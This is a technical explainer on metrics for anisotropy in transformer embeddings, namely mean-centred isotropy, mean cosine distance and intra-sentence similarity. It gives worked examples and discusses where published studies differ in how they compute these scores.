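# Measuring Anisotropy in Transformer Layers: Mean-Centred Isotropy, Mean Cosine Distance and Intra-Sentence Similarity

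## What does it mean for token embeddings to be isotropic?

A language model represents every piece of text as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Anisotropy is the tendency of these vectors to cluster in a few of the many directions available, and isotropy is the absence of that tendency. Researchers have tried to measure it since the mid-2010s, first for tables of word vectors and later for each layer of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, note that no metric is universally accepted. To compare one-language and many-language models, they focused on mean-centred isotropy, which is based on the angles between a sentence's vectors after their average has been subtracted, and they left alternative metrics to an appendix. Other groups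 use metrics based on variance, and the two approaches can place the same layer at opposite ends of the scale. Much of that disagreement arises because the literature uses the word "isotropic" in two senses.

### Tokens, layers and vectors

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a starting vector for each one. Each layer in turn then updates every token's vector with information from other tokens' vectors, so in the upper layers the vector reflects the sentence as well as the word. A token embedding is the vector a model holds for one token at one layer. Papers also call it a "hidden state" or "contextual embedding". The base version of BERT, a 2018 Google model used in much of this research, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. Llama-65B has 8,192 numbers per vector.

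Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe only look up one fixed vector per word, called a static embedding, so "bark" has the same vector whether it means a dog's bark or a tree's.

A vector is a point in space, or an arrow to that point from the origin, where every number is zero. Four toy embeddings, (11, 0), (9, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1), are enough to show the few geometric quantities needed here.

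Their mean vector is the average of each coordinate, here (10, 0).

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals their dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. For example, it is 1 for (11, 0) and (9, 0), and 99/101, or about 0.98, for (10, 1) and (10, −1), the pair furthest apart in angle.

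The covariance matrix describes how the points scatter around their mean. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one coordinate, which is the average squared distance from that coordinate's mean. Each of the other entries measures how much two coordinates rise and fall together. The toy points differ from their mean by (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so both variances are 0.5 and the other entries are 0.

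The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are the variances along the cloud's principal axes, which need not line up with the coordinate axes. For example, a covariance matrix with rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) describes a cloud stretched along the diagonal, with eigenvalues of 1.8 along that diagonal and 0.2 across it. For the toy points, both eigenvalues are 0.5.

### Two senses of one word

Whether the four toy points are isotropic depends on whether we measure from the origin or from their mean. Seen from the origin, they all lie in nearly the same direction, inside a very thin cone, but they spread equally along both axes around their mean.

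*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) uses directional isotropy, which is measured from the origin. Vectors are isotropic in this sense if they point evenly in all directions, so that randomly chosen words have an average cosine similarity of 0. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) uses variance isotropy, which is measured around the mean. It requires a cloud of vectors to have equal variance in every direction, so that the covariance matrix is proportional to the identity matrix (one number repeated down the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). The position of the mean doesn't affect variance isotropy.

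Each property can hold without the other. Subtracting the mean from the toy points lowers their cosines from about 1 to 0 or −1 but leaves the covariance matrix unchanged. The points (5, 0), (−5, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have the same directions as the centred toy points, and so the same pairwise cosines, but their variance is 12.5 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second.

In high dimensions, isotropic embeddings can form a round ball of points far from the origin. If each embedding is a shared mean m plus random scatter with variance σ² in each of d dimensions, and the scatter of different embeddings is unrelated, the dot product of two embeddings averages |m|², while the squared length of each averages |m|² + dσ². Their typical cosine is therefore about |m|² / (|m|² + dσ²). With 768 dimensions and σ = 1, the scatter has a length of about 28. If the mean is equally long, the average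 cosine is 0.5. If the mean is three times as long, the average cosine is 0.9, although the ball is still round. Real layers also sit away from the origin. On a Wikipedia corpus, Rudman and colleagues found that the coordinates of GPT-2's mean vector ranged from −32 to 198.

An average cosine of 0 is also not enough to establish directional isotropy, because positive cosines between vectors pointing in similar directions can cancel negative cosines between vectors pointing in opposite directions. Rudman and colleagues drew points from a two-dimensional cloud centred on the origin, with 75 times more variance along one axis than the other. Most of the vectors pointed roughly left or right, but their average cosine was the same as for a round cloud.

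Papers often switch between the senses of isotropy. Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, define an isotropic space as one where "every direction is equally probable", then base their proofs on IsoScore, a measure of variance isotropy that discards the mean. Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, keep the two senses separate. They trained nine open models further on ten African languages, in some runs with a penalty on high cosine similarity. In Gemma 3 1B, this penalty cut the final layer's average cosine by 0.222, so the vectors became more spread out in direction. In the same runs, IsoScore fell by 0.011, compared with 0.003 without the penalty, so the variance became slightly less even. The vectors therefore became more isotropic by average cosine but less isotropic by IsoScore, though the IsoScore changes are too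 small to support a strong conclusion.

Rudman and colleagues hold that a score that changes with the mean does not measure isotropy. That seems right as a reading of the statistical definition, but the origin matters in a language model. The model scores each candidate for the next word by a dot product taken from the origin, and the cosine between two words is measured from there too. A large shared mean affects both but does not show up in the covariance matrix. It seems better to keep both senses of isotropy, the one that depends on the mean and the one that doesn't, and always name the one in use.

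### What cosine to expect by chance

If embeddings are spread evenly over all directions, the cosine similarity of two unrelated embeddings has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Cosine depends only on direction, so we can scale both vectors to length 1 and rotate the space until one lies along the first axis. Their cosine is then the other vector's first coordinate. That coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d, which makes the standard deviation 1/√d.

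The cosine between two random vectors varies widely in two or three dimensions, but its spread shrinks fast as the number of dimensions grows. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, concludes that two random vectors in high dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the full distribution. In d dimensions, the density at cosine z is proportional to (1 − z²)^((d − 3)/2). At 768 dimensions, more than 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within 0.108 of zero.

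| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | 95% of random pairs fall below |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.059 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.018 |

For isotropic vectors, a cosine of 0.05 is unremarkable at 768 dimensions but more than three standard deviations above the mean at 4,096. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) discuss this problem in an appendix to *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, conceding that "high" cosine values are an unconvincing definition of anisotropy. They sampled pairs of vectors from isotropic normal distributions of increasing dimension and plotted the 95th percentile of the cosines alongside the average cosines of real transformers for text and other kinds of data. The transformers' averages were far higher than isotropic vectors would plausibly produce. For larger models, they suggest new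 metrics that take into account the distribution of cosines expected by chance.

Their comparison is, if anything, lenient, because the 95th percentile describes single pairs, whereas the transformer figures are averages over many pairs, which vary much less. For example, Meyer and Buys average over 1,000 random pairs per layer. At 768 dimensions, an isotropic layer would give an average within about 0.004 of zero nearly every time. Even an average cosine of 0.02 would be a clear departure from directional isotropy, though perhaps too small to matter.

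The 1/√d rule also requires equal variance in all d dimensions. If a centred layer had all its variance spread evenly over 16 of its 768 directions, its cosines would still average 0, but their standard deviation would be 0.25, as in a 16-dimensional ball.

### Why anyone measured it

Isotropy entered the study of word vectors as an assumption in a proof. In *RAND-WALK*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) wanted to explain why static embeddings work so well. In their model, a vector c represents what the text is currently about and drifts slowly through space. A word with vector v appears with probability exp(c·v)/Z(c), where Z(c) is the sum of exp(c·v) over the whole vocabulary. Z(c) generally changes with c, but it is nearly constant if the word vectors are isotropic, meaning they have no preferred direction. The dot product of two word vectors then approximates how much more often the words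 occur together than chance would predict. Using vectors trained on Wikipedia, they computed Z(c) for 1,000 random directions of c and found it mostly within 10% of its average.

*All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) expands Z(c) into a series that connects the two senses of isotropy. The first term is the number of words. The second is the dot product of c with the sum of all word vectors, which vanishes for every c only if the mean is zero. The third is half the sum of (c·v)², which is the same in every direction only if the vectors have equal spread in every direction. A constant Z(c) therefore requires zero mean to first order and, to second order, equal variance in every direction as well. The paper bases an early isotropy measure, the partition score, on how close Z(c) is to constant.

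They also found that real static embeddings meet neither condition. In the sets they tested, the mean vector was between a sixth and a half as long as the average word vector. For one version of word2vec, the mean vector had length 1.25 and the average word vector 2.32, which gives an average cosine of very roughly 0.3 by the formula for the ball. After they subtracted the mean, most of the vectors' remaining length lay in about 8 of 300 dimensions. The top few directions partly encoded how common a word is.

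Mu and Viswanath subtracted the mean and deleted those top directions, about one for every hundred dimensions. This improved results by an average of 4% on 21 datasets that compare a model's similarity scores for sentence pairs with human ratings. They also call the gains consistent across their seven word-similarity tests, although GloVe's score on one small set, RG65, dropped from 77.0 to 74.4. The results made a good case that isotropy helps when comparing static vectors by cosine, though that doesn't mean it helps in other uses of the vectors.

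In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) trained a translation model and found that nearly all pairs of word vectors in its vocabulary had positive cosines. Their explanation starts with the common practice of using one table of vectors both to look up input words and to score candidates for the next word. For each prediction, training moves the correct word's vector towards the current hidden state and all other vectors away from it. A rare word is almost never the correct one, so its vector moves away from nearly every hidden state. If one direction leads away from all hidden states, the rare words' vectors move along it together. Gao and colleagues prove that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states (the smallest convex region that contains them all) does not contain the origin.

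Adding a penalty on the cosine between word vectors improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.0 points on one benchmark. It also improved translation between English and German by about one point of BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. The penalty helped, but this doesn't quite prove that crowding among the vectors was the underlying problem. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that the crowding can persist under this penalty. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) traces the problem to rare tokens in particular, since freezing their vectors during training reduced it for the whole vocabulary.

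That work concerned the vocabulary table, which has one vector per word. Ethayarajh examined the layers of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older model that is not a transformer, and found a non-zero average cosine in every layer above the input. In GPT-2's last layer, two random words had a cosine similarity close to 1. This baseline affects how to interpret any other cosine. If a word's vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95, context hardly alters the word's vector in a directionally isotropic layer, but alters it a great deal in a layer where any two random words reach 0.99.

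Godey and colleagues then found high average cosines in models that read single characters or bytes, and in models for speech and images, so rare words cannot be the whole cause. The crowding persists in newer language models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 between random pairs across 21 of these models, in the layers where different languages looked most alike.

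Early papers treated anisotropy as a defect. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes how that view has softened, partly because some of the evidence came from fragile metrics. Trott and Rivière suggest that a model may have more trouble telling "tree bark" from "dog bark" if it packs its embeddings into a narrower cone. However, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, two of the model families with the most extreme anisotropy in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, were also the best at carrying skills from one language to another. Researchers therefore want an isotropy measure to help them determine how spread out a layer's vectors are and whether that spread affects what the model can do.

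## How are mean-centred isotropy, mean cosine distance and intra-sentence similarity computed?

Trott and Rivière ran short English and Spanish sentences, such as "She liked the marinated lamb", through 24 models from the BERT family and its relatives. At every layer, they computed one score per sentence from its token embeddings. They call mean-centred isotropy "Centered Isotropy", and their appendix gives mean cosine distance and intra-sentence similarity as alternatives. All three are averages of cosines and take only a few lines of code. However, the paper does not specify a detail that changes the numbers, and other papers use similar names for different calculations.

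### The three scores

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the token embeddings of one sentence at one layer, and let x̄ be their mean vector.

Mean cosine distance is the average cosine distance between the sentence's tokens:

mean cosine distance = [sum of 1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i < j] / [n(n − 1)/2]

1. Run the sentence through the model and take its n token embeddings at one layer.
2. For each pair of tokens, compute the cosine similarity and subtract it from 1.
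3. Add up these distances and divide by the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2.

A sentence of seven tokens has 21 token pairs. The score is 0 if all the embeddings point in the same direction. A higher score means the embeddings point in more varied directions, which Trott and Rivière interpret as greater isotropy.

Mean-centred isotropy is the same average, taken after subtracting the sentence's mean vector:

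mean-centred isotropy = [sum of 1 − cos(xᵢ − x̄, xⱼ − x̄) over all pairs i < j] / [n(n − 1)/2]

1. Average the n token embeddings to get x̄.
2. Subtract x̄ from each embedding.
3. Divide each result by its own length, so that every vector has length 1.
4. Compute the mean cosine distance of these vectors.

Here too, a higher score means more isotropic embeddings. Dividing by length in step 3 doesn't change the score, because cosine ignores length, but it lets a program compute each cosine as a dot product. Dividing by length before subtracting the mean would change the score, because long embeddings would no longer affect the mean more than short ones. Trott and Rivière list the centring first.

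Intra-sentence similarity comes from Ethayarajh, and compares each token with the sentence's mean instead of with the other tokens:

intra-sentence similarity = [sum of cos(xᵢ, x̄) over all tokens i] / n

1. Average the n token embeddings to get x̄.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between each embedding and x̄.
3. Average the n results.

A high score means that the token vectors all point in roughly the direction of their average, so Trott and Rivière interpret a higher score as lower isotropy. Ethayarajh instead used the score to study how context changes a word's vector, in particular whether the words of a sentence converge on a common vector in the upper layers or stay distinct.

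### Four tokens, worked through

Suppose a sentence has four tokens with the embeddings A = (10, 1, 0), B = (10, −1, 0), C = (10, 0, 1) and D = (10, 0, −1). Each has length √101, or about 10.05. Their mean is (10, 0, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1).

There are six pairs. A and B lie on opposite sides of the mean, as do C and D. In each of the other four pairs, the two points are at right angles as seen from the mean.

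| Pairs | Cosine before centring | Distance before centring | Cosine after centring | Distance after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B, C–D | 99/101 = 0.980 | 0.020 | −1 | 2 |
| A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D | 100/101 = 0.990 | 0.010 | 0 | 1 |

The mean cosine distance is (2 × 2/101 + 4 × 1/101) / 6, or 0.013. Each token has a cosine of 10/√101 with the mean, so the intra-sentence similarity is 0.995. The mean-centred isotropy is (2 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 6, or 1.333.

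These tokens appear to point in almost the same direction when measured by mean cosine distance and intra-sentence similarity. But by mean-centred isotropy they are as spread out as four tokens can be, because subtracting the mean removes the 10 they all share.

### Distance or similarity?

In their appendix, Trott and Rivière describe intra-sentence similarity as the cosine distance between each token embedding and the sentence average. "Distance" is almost certainly a slip, because they treat a higher value as a sign of lower isotropy, which makes sense only for a similarity. Their plot caption and Ethayarajh's definition also use "similarity". Taken literally, their wording would give 0.005 for the four tokens instead of 0.995.

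### Does a token pair with itself?

Trott and Rivière also don't specify whether the average distance over "each pair of embeddings" includes pairs of a token with itself. These self-pairs have a distance of 0, so including them lowers the average. A program that averages a full n-by-n table of distances includes them, while one that goes through each pair of different tokens once leaves them out, as the formulas above do. The code that Trott and Rivière released on GitHub is the place to check which method they used.

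The table has n² entries, and the n entries on the diagonal are zero, so including self-pairs multiplies the score by (n − 1)/n. For the four tokens above, this lowers mean cosine distance from 0.013 to 0.010 and mean-centred isotropy from 1.333 to exactly 1.

Whether self-pairs are included also determines the highest possible score. If the n centred embeddings are scaled to length 1 and added up, the squared length of the sum equals n, from each vector's product with itself, plus the cosines of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different vectors. A squared length can't be negative, so the average of those cosines is at least −1/(n − 1). Mean-centred isotropy can therefore reach n/(n − 1) without self-pairs, but can't exceed 1 with them. Any published value above 1 must come from a calculation without self-pairs.

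The same reasoning can show whether other papers included self-pairs. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, studied transformers that split an image into 196 patches and treat each patch as a token. He subtracted the image's mean vector from the patch embeddings and averaged their pairwise cosines, which is mean-centred isotropy expressed as a similarity. The average was −0.004 in many layers and −0.005 in a few. An average that includes self-pairs can't fall below 0, so he must have left them out. The lowest possible value for 196 tokens is −1/195, or −0.0051, so the embeddings in those layers were about as spread out as this score can measure.

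Some papers state whether the average includes the diagonal, where each vector is compared with itself. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compares vectors for ten unrelated sentences in Mamba, a language model that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention, and its caption specifies "diagonal excluded". For one kind of vector the average cosine was 0.453, and including the diagonal would have raised it to 0.508.

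Whether self-pairs are included makes little difference for 196 patches but a considerable difference for sentences of five or six words. Without self-pairs, the highest possible mean-centred isotropy is 1.167 for seven tokens and 1.143 for eight, so one extra token lowers the maximum by 0.024. In Trott and Rivière's study, the multilingual models split words into more tokens than the monolingual models did and had mean-centred isotropy about 0.02 lower. If the code leaves out self-pairs, some of that gap may come from token count alone.

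### A baseline for the whole layer

Tokens in a sentence could be close together because they share that sentence or because everything in the layer is close together, and scores for single sentences can't separate the two cases. The average random cosine helps to do so because it compares tokens from unrelated sentences across a corpus. Ethayarajh estimated it from 1,000 randomly sampled words per layer and used it as a baseline for his measures of contextuality.

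He used two such measures besides intra-sentence similarity. One is a word's self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between its embeddings in different sentences, leaving out each embedding's cosine with itself. It is 1 if context doesn't change the word's vector, and it falls as the vector depends more on context.

The maximum explainable variance of a word is the largest share of its embeddings' total squared length that lies along a single direction. It equals σ₁² / Σσᵢ², where the σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix of those embeddings. It is an upper limit on how well one static vector could replace all of the word's embeddings.

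Ethayarajh subtracted the layer's average cosine similarity between random words from self-similarity and intra-sentence similarity. For maximum explainable variance, he subtracted the same measure computed for a random assortment of words. He did this to remove the effect of anisotropy and leave the effect of context. Trott and Rivière describe no such subtraction, since they wanted to measure the anisotropy that Ethayarajh wanted to remove. Intra-sentence similarities from the two papers therefore can't be compared without checking whether the baseline has been subtracted.

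Chen, Ding and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Improving Text Generation Evaluation with Batch Centering and Tempered Word Mover Distance* that the mathematical and statistical meaning of subtracting the baseline, which is the average cosine between random words, "remains unclear". One problem is that the maximum adjusted similarity varies between layers. It is 0.01 in a layer with a baseline of 0.99, but 0.7 in a layer with a baseline of 0.3.

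Intra-sentence similarity has a second problem. Its baseline is the cosine between two words, but its score is the cosine between a word and a mean that includes that word. Ten embeddings of equal length at right angles to one another have pairwise cosines of 0, yet each has a cosine of 1/√10, or 0.32, with their mean. If every pair instead has a cosine of 0.3, each embedding has a cosine of 0.61 with the mean. Ten words from ten unrelated sentences could therefore score 0.31 above the baseline.

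Ethayarajh reported adjusted scores above 0.20 in all but one layer of BERT and ELMo, and concluded that words in the same sentence are more alike in BERT than random words. The conclusion may well be right, but the way the scores are calculated could by itself produce an excess of that size. A fairer baseline would be the intra-sentence similarity of artificial sentences made of words from unrelated sentences. Chen and colleagues avoided the mismatch by using a different quantity with a similar name, "intra-similarity", which is the cosine between two random words of the same sentence, or 1 minus the mean cosine distance.

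The average cosine between random pairs also depends on what each vector represents. Meyer and Buys drew pairs of tokens. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses 10,000 random pairs per layer, but each vector is the mean of all the token embeddings in a code sample.

Averaging tokens before comparing them raises their cosine similarity. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) explains this by modelling a layer as a shared mean plus random scatter, like the round ball in the previous section. Averaging n tokens leaves the shared mean intact and divides the typical length of the scatter by √n. In a layer where two tokens have a typical cosine of 0.5, two averages of 100 tokens each would have a typical cosine of 0.99.

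The study of code models also reports a mean-norm ratio, the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors. If all the vectors are equally long, the ratio equals their average cosine with the mean, which is intra-sentence similarity computed over a whole collection. For the four tokens above, both measures are 0.995.

### Which mean to subtract

Mean-centred isotropy subtracts the mean of a single sentence. Other researchers subtract the mean of a cluster of similar tokens or of an entire layer, and also call the result "centred".

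Adding a second sentence to the earlier example shows the difference. The first sentence now has the original four tokens shifted by 3 along the second axis, to (10, 4, 0), (10, 2, 0), (10, 3, 1) and (10, 3, −1). The second sentence has the original four tokens shifted by −3 along the same axis. If these eight tokens are the whole layer, the layer's mean is (10, 0, 0), while the first sentence's mean is (10, 3, 0).

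| Vector subtracted from the first sentence's tokens | Mean cosine distance within that sentence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.012 |
| The layer's mean, (10, 0, 0) | 0.068 |
| The sentence's mean, (10, 3, 0) | 1.333 |

Subtracting the layer mean removes the 10 that all eight tokens share but keeps the 3 that distinguishes the first sentence from the second, so the first sentence's tokens still point in nearly the same direction. Subtracting the sentence mean also removes the 3, leaving only the differences between the sentence's tokens.

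Whether to keep that 3 depends on what is being measured. If it reflects what the sentence is about, it can be left out when measuring how far a model separates the words within a sentence, but not when measuring how it separates sentences.

Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of centring in BERT and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. When they subtracted a layer's mean over a whole corpus, which they call corpus-mean centring, random words had an average cosine of about 0, and words of the same sentence grew more similar in higher layers. With sentence centring, the average cosine was about 0 for both random words and words of the same sentence. They concluded that subtracting the sentence's mean removes information its words share.

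The near-zero cosine within sentences is a result of centring, not a finding about BERT. Centred vectors sum to zero, so if they have similar lengths, their average pairwise cosine must be close to −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of vectors.

Chen and colleagues also tested how the choice of mean affects the match between similarity scores and human ratings of sentence pairs. For speed, they replaced the corpus mean with the mean of each batch of sentences processed together, which gave nearly the same values. Subtracting the batch mean raised the correlation with the ratings by an average of 3.41 points, whereas sentence centring lowered it by 0.02. Sentence centring can't be used with scores that compare sentences by their mean vectors, because it makes every sentence's mean zero. It also leaves intra-sentence similarity undefined, because the cosine with a zero vector is undefined.

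Sentence length affects how much sentence centring removes. Under the shared-mean model in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, if the words of a sentence were unrelated, the sentence's mean would differ from the layer's mean by about 38% of a single token's scatter for seven tokens and 10% for a hundred. In long texts, centring on the sentence's mean would then give nearly the same result as centring on the layer's mean. Real sentences have a topic and a style, so their means probably stay further from the layer's mean than this model predicts.

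Centring on clusters falls between the two. *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* argues that embeddings form isolated clusters, and that the space is isotropic when viewed differently from usual. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) tested a similar idea in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*. They grouped a layer's embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, and subtracted each cluster's mean from its members. They then computed the partition score, which is 1 when embeddings are perfectly isotropic.

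BERT's partition score was 0.00005 before centring, 0.010 with one cluster (equivalent to centring on the whole set of embeddings) and 0.262 with 20 clusters. RoBERTa reached 0.603 with 20 clusters, while GPT-2 stayed below 10⁻⁴⁰ throughout. Part of the rise is an effect of the method, because adding clusters brings each token closer to its cluster's mean, and the score moves towards 1 as vectors get shorter. With one cluster per token, every centred vector would be zero and the score would be exactly 1.

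Rajaee and Pilehvar found that most of these clusters contain punctuation and others contain common words such as "the", so full stops from many different sentences can share a cluster. Cluster centring removes what those full stops have in common, whereas sentence centring removes what a full stop shares with the other words in its sentence.

Subtracting the layer's mean has its own drawback for measuring isotropy, because it brings the average cosine between random pairs of vectors to about 0 even for a cloud as stretched as the one Rudman and colleagues drew. The mean cosine distance within a sentence remains informative after layer centring, as the 0.068 in the table shows, because each sentence's vectors can still lie to one side of the layer's mean.

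Researchers who treat anisotropy as a nuisance often centre a layer's vectors before comparing them. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, predicted how the average embedding of each of 1,000 frequent vocabulary entries changes from layer to layer in models such as GPT-2 and Qwen-3-14B. They centred the full set of averages before comparing predictions with the true values. Their mean counts "the" once, whereas Chen and colleagues' corpus mean counts it every time it occurs. Adler and colleagues report a "centered cosine similarity" above 0.9 in GPT-2's middle layers, which indicates accurate predictions. In Krishna Kumar's tables, a value of 0.9 for a quantity with almost the same name would mean that an image's patches had nearly all collapsed into one direction.

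## What does each of the three measures reward, and what can it not see?

A little algebra shows that each of the three cosine-based scores depends mainly on the length of a single average vector, and that mean cosine distance and intra-sentence similarity use the same vector. A sentence's tokens can therefore be arranged in very different ways without changing any of the scores.

### Mean cosine distance

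Dividing each token embedding xᵢ by its length gives a unit vector uᵢ with the same direction. Let ū be the mean of the n vectors uᵢ. Its length |ū| is 1 if all the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if their directions cancel out.

As the previous section showed, the squared length of the sum u₁ + … + uₙ equals n plus the cosines of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different vectors. Those cosines average c, the mean pairwise cosine, and the length of the sum is n|ū|. So

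n²|ū|² = n + n(n − 1)c

c = (n|ū|² − 1) / (n − 1)

mean cosine distance = 1 − c = n(1 − |ū|²) / (n − 1)

With self-pairs included, mean cosine distance is simply 1 − |ū|².

For the four tokens of the previous section, (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1), |ū|² is 100/101. The formula gives 4 × (1/101) / 3, or 0.013, which matches the pair-by-pair calculation.

The identity is well known outside research on isotropy. *Group average agglomerative clustering*, a Stanford NLP Group page from an information retrieval textbook, uses the fact that the sum of the similarities between individual vectors equals the similarity of their sums. This makes it possible to measure how coherent a group of documents is without comparing every pair. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) gives a version for two sets of vectors, where the mean cosine between the sets is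 the dot product of their mean unit vectors. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026) uses the one-set formula to compute exact mean cosines for about six million comments in a single pass.

Liu also points out that, for unit vectors, the mean cosine is one minus half the mean squared distance between pairs. Mean cosine distance is therefore the variance of the unit vectors summed over all dimensions, with n − 1 as the divisor. It does not show whether that variance lies along one dimension or is spread evenly over hundreds.

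A large component shared by all the tokens lowers the score, whereas the lengths of the embeddings have no effect on it.

### Intra-sentence similarity is the same quantity on another scale

Suppose that all of a sentence's embeddings have the same length r. The sentence's mean vector x̄ is then r times ū, so the two point in the same direction. The cosine between token i and x̄ is uᵢ·ū / |ū|. Averaging over the tokens replaces uᵢ with ū, which leaves ū·ū / |ū|, or |ū|. Intra-sentence similarity is therefore the length of ū, and the formula for c gives

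(intra-sentence similarity)² = |ū|² = c + (1 − c)/n

Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, derived an equivalent expression for the squared length of a text's mean vector as part of a proof about text embeddings. The proof also requires embeddings of equal length. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, produces these if its learned settings are the same in every dimension, as the paper assumes. That is true when training starts but not afterwards, so equal length is an approximation for BERT, which normalises the output of every layer, and a worse one for GPT-2, which normalises the inputs instead.

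When token embeddings differ in length, intra-sentence similarity equals |ū| times the cosine between ū, the mean of the embeddings after each is scaled to unit length, and x̄, the mean of the unscaled embeddings. It is at most |ū|, and is lower than that when long embeddings pull x̄ away from the direction of ū, which counts every token equally.

If a sentence's n token embeddings have equal length and are at right angles to one another, their average pairwise cosine c is 0, but their intra-sentence similarity is 1/√n, which is 0.38 for seven tokens and 0.10 for a hundred. For the same n, embeddings of equal length can score lower only if c is negative.

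Neuroscientists use both scales. To find out whether a neuron fires at a particular point in a brain rhythm, they treat the rhythm's angle at each spike as a unit vector in the plane. In *Movement-related coupling of human subthalamic nucleus spikes to cortical gamma*, the phase-locking value is the length of the mean of these vectors, |ū|, and the pairwise phase consistency is n/(n − 1) × (|ū|² − 1/n), which is c. The phase-locking value comes out too high when there are few spikes, and the pairwise version corrects for that. *Ripples reflect a spectrum of synchronous spiking activity* uses the pairwise version to get a measure that doesn't depend on the number of observations. It averages the dot products of all pairs of unit vectors after removing the diagonal, which is mean cosine distance without self-pairs, expressed as a similarity. A sentence of seven tokens is a very small sample,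 so the same reasoning favours mean cosine distance over intra-sentence similarity.

Mean cosine distance and intra-sentence similarity measure nearly the same thing, so their agreement is not independent evidence. In the appendix by Trott and Rivière, multilingual models had both lower mean cosine distance and higher intra-sentence similarity than monolingual models. If the embeddings have about the same length, the first result largely implies the second.

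The average cosine between random pairs and the mean-norm ratio can carry the same information, although *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* describes them as complementary. For thousands of equally long vectors, the cosine is the square of the ratio, so an average cosine of 0.81 goes with a ratio of 0.9.

Hara and colleagues measured how tightly the tokens of a text cluster using the average cosine, with self-pairs included, and the tokens' variance divided by the squared length of their mean. Models fine-tuned to produce text embeddings generally had higher cosines and smaller relative variance than the models they came from, and Hara and colleagues treat the cosines as support for the variance result. If all the tokens have the same length, the average cosine is |ū|² and the relative variance is 1/|ū|² − 1, where ū is the mean of the tokens scaled to unit length,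 so each measure determines the other.

### What subtracting the average random cosine leaves behind

Ethayarajh subtracts a baseline, the average cosine between random words, from intra-sentence similarity, but the baseline is on the scale of c and intra-sentence similarity is on the scale of |ū|.

Suppose ten words come from ten unrelated sentences, in a layer where random words have an average cosine of 0.6. Their intra-sentence similarity is √(0.6 + 0.4/10) = √0.64 = 0.8. Subtracting the 0.6 baseline leaves 0.2, even though the words come from unrelated sentences.

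Leaving each word out of its own mean would only partly fix this. If we compare a word's unit vector with the mean of ten other random words' unit vectors, their dot product averages 0.6 and the mean's length is 0.8, so the cosine is about 0.75. This removes only 0.05 of the excess, and the other 0.15 remains because averaging ten words cancels much of what distinguishes them, so their mean lies closer to the shared direction than any single word does.

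The table shows how much remains after the subtraction when the words are unrelated and their embeddings are equally long.

| Average cosine between random words | 10 words | 30 words | Very long sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Ethayarajh's adjusted intra-sentence similarity scores for BERT and ELMo were above 0.20 in all but one layer, but ten unrelated words would also score above 0.20 wherever the baseline similarity is below 0.6.

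The remainder also distorts comparisons between layers. Above a baseline of 0.25, it shrinks as the baseline grows, whatever the sentence length. Ethayarajh found that BERT's adjusted similarity fell in the upper layers and concluded that the words of a sentence drift apart there. But the baseline generally rises in the upper layers, which would lower the adjusted score even if the words stayed equally related. ELMo's adjusted similarity rose in its upper layers, which the remainder can't easily explain unless the baseline was still small.

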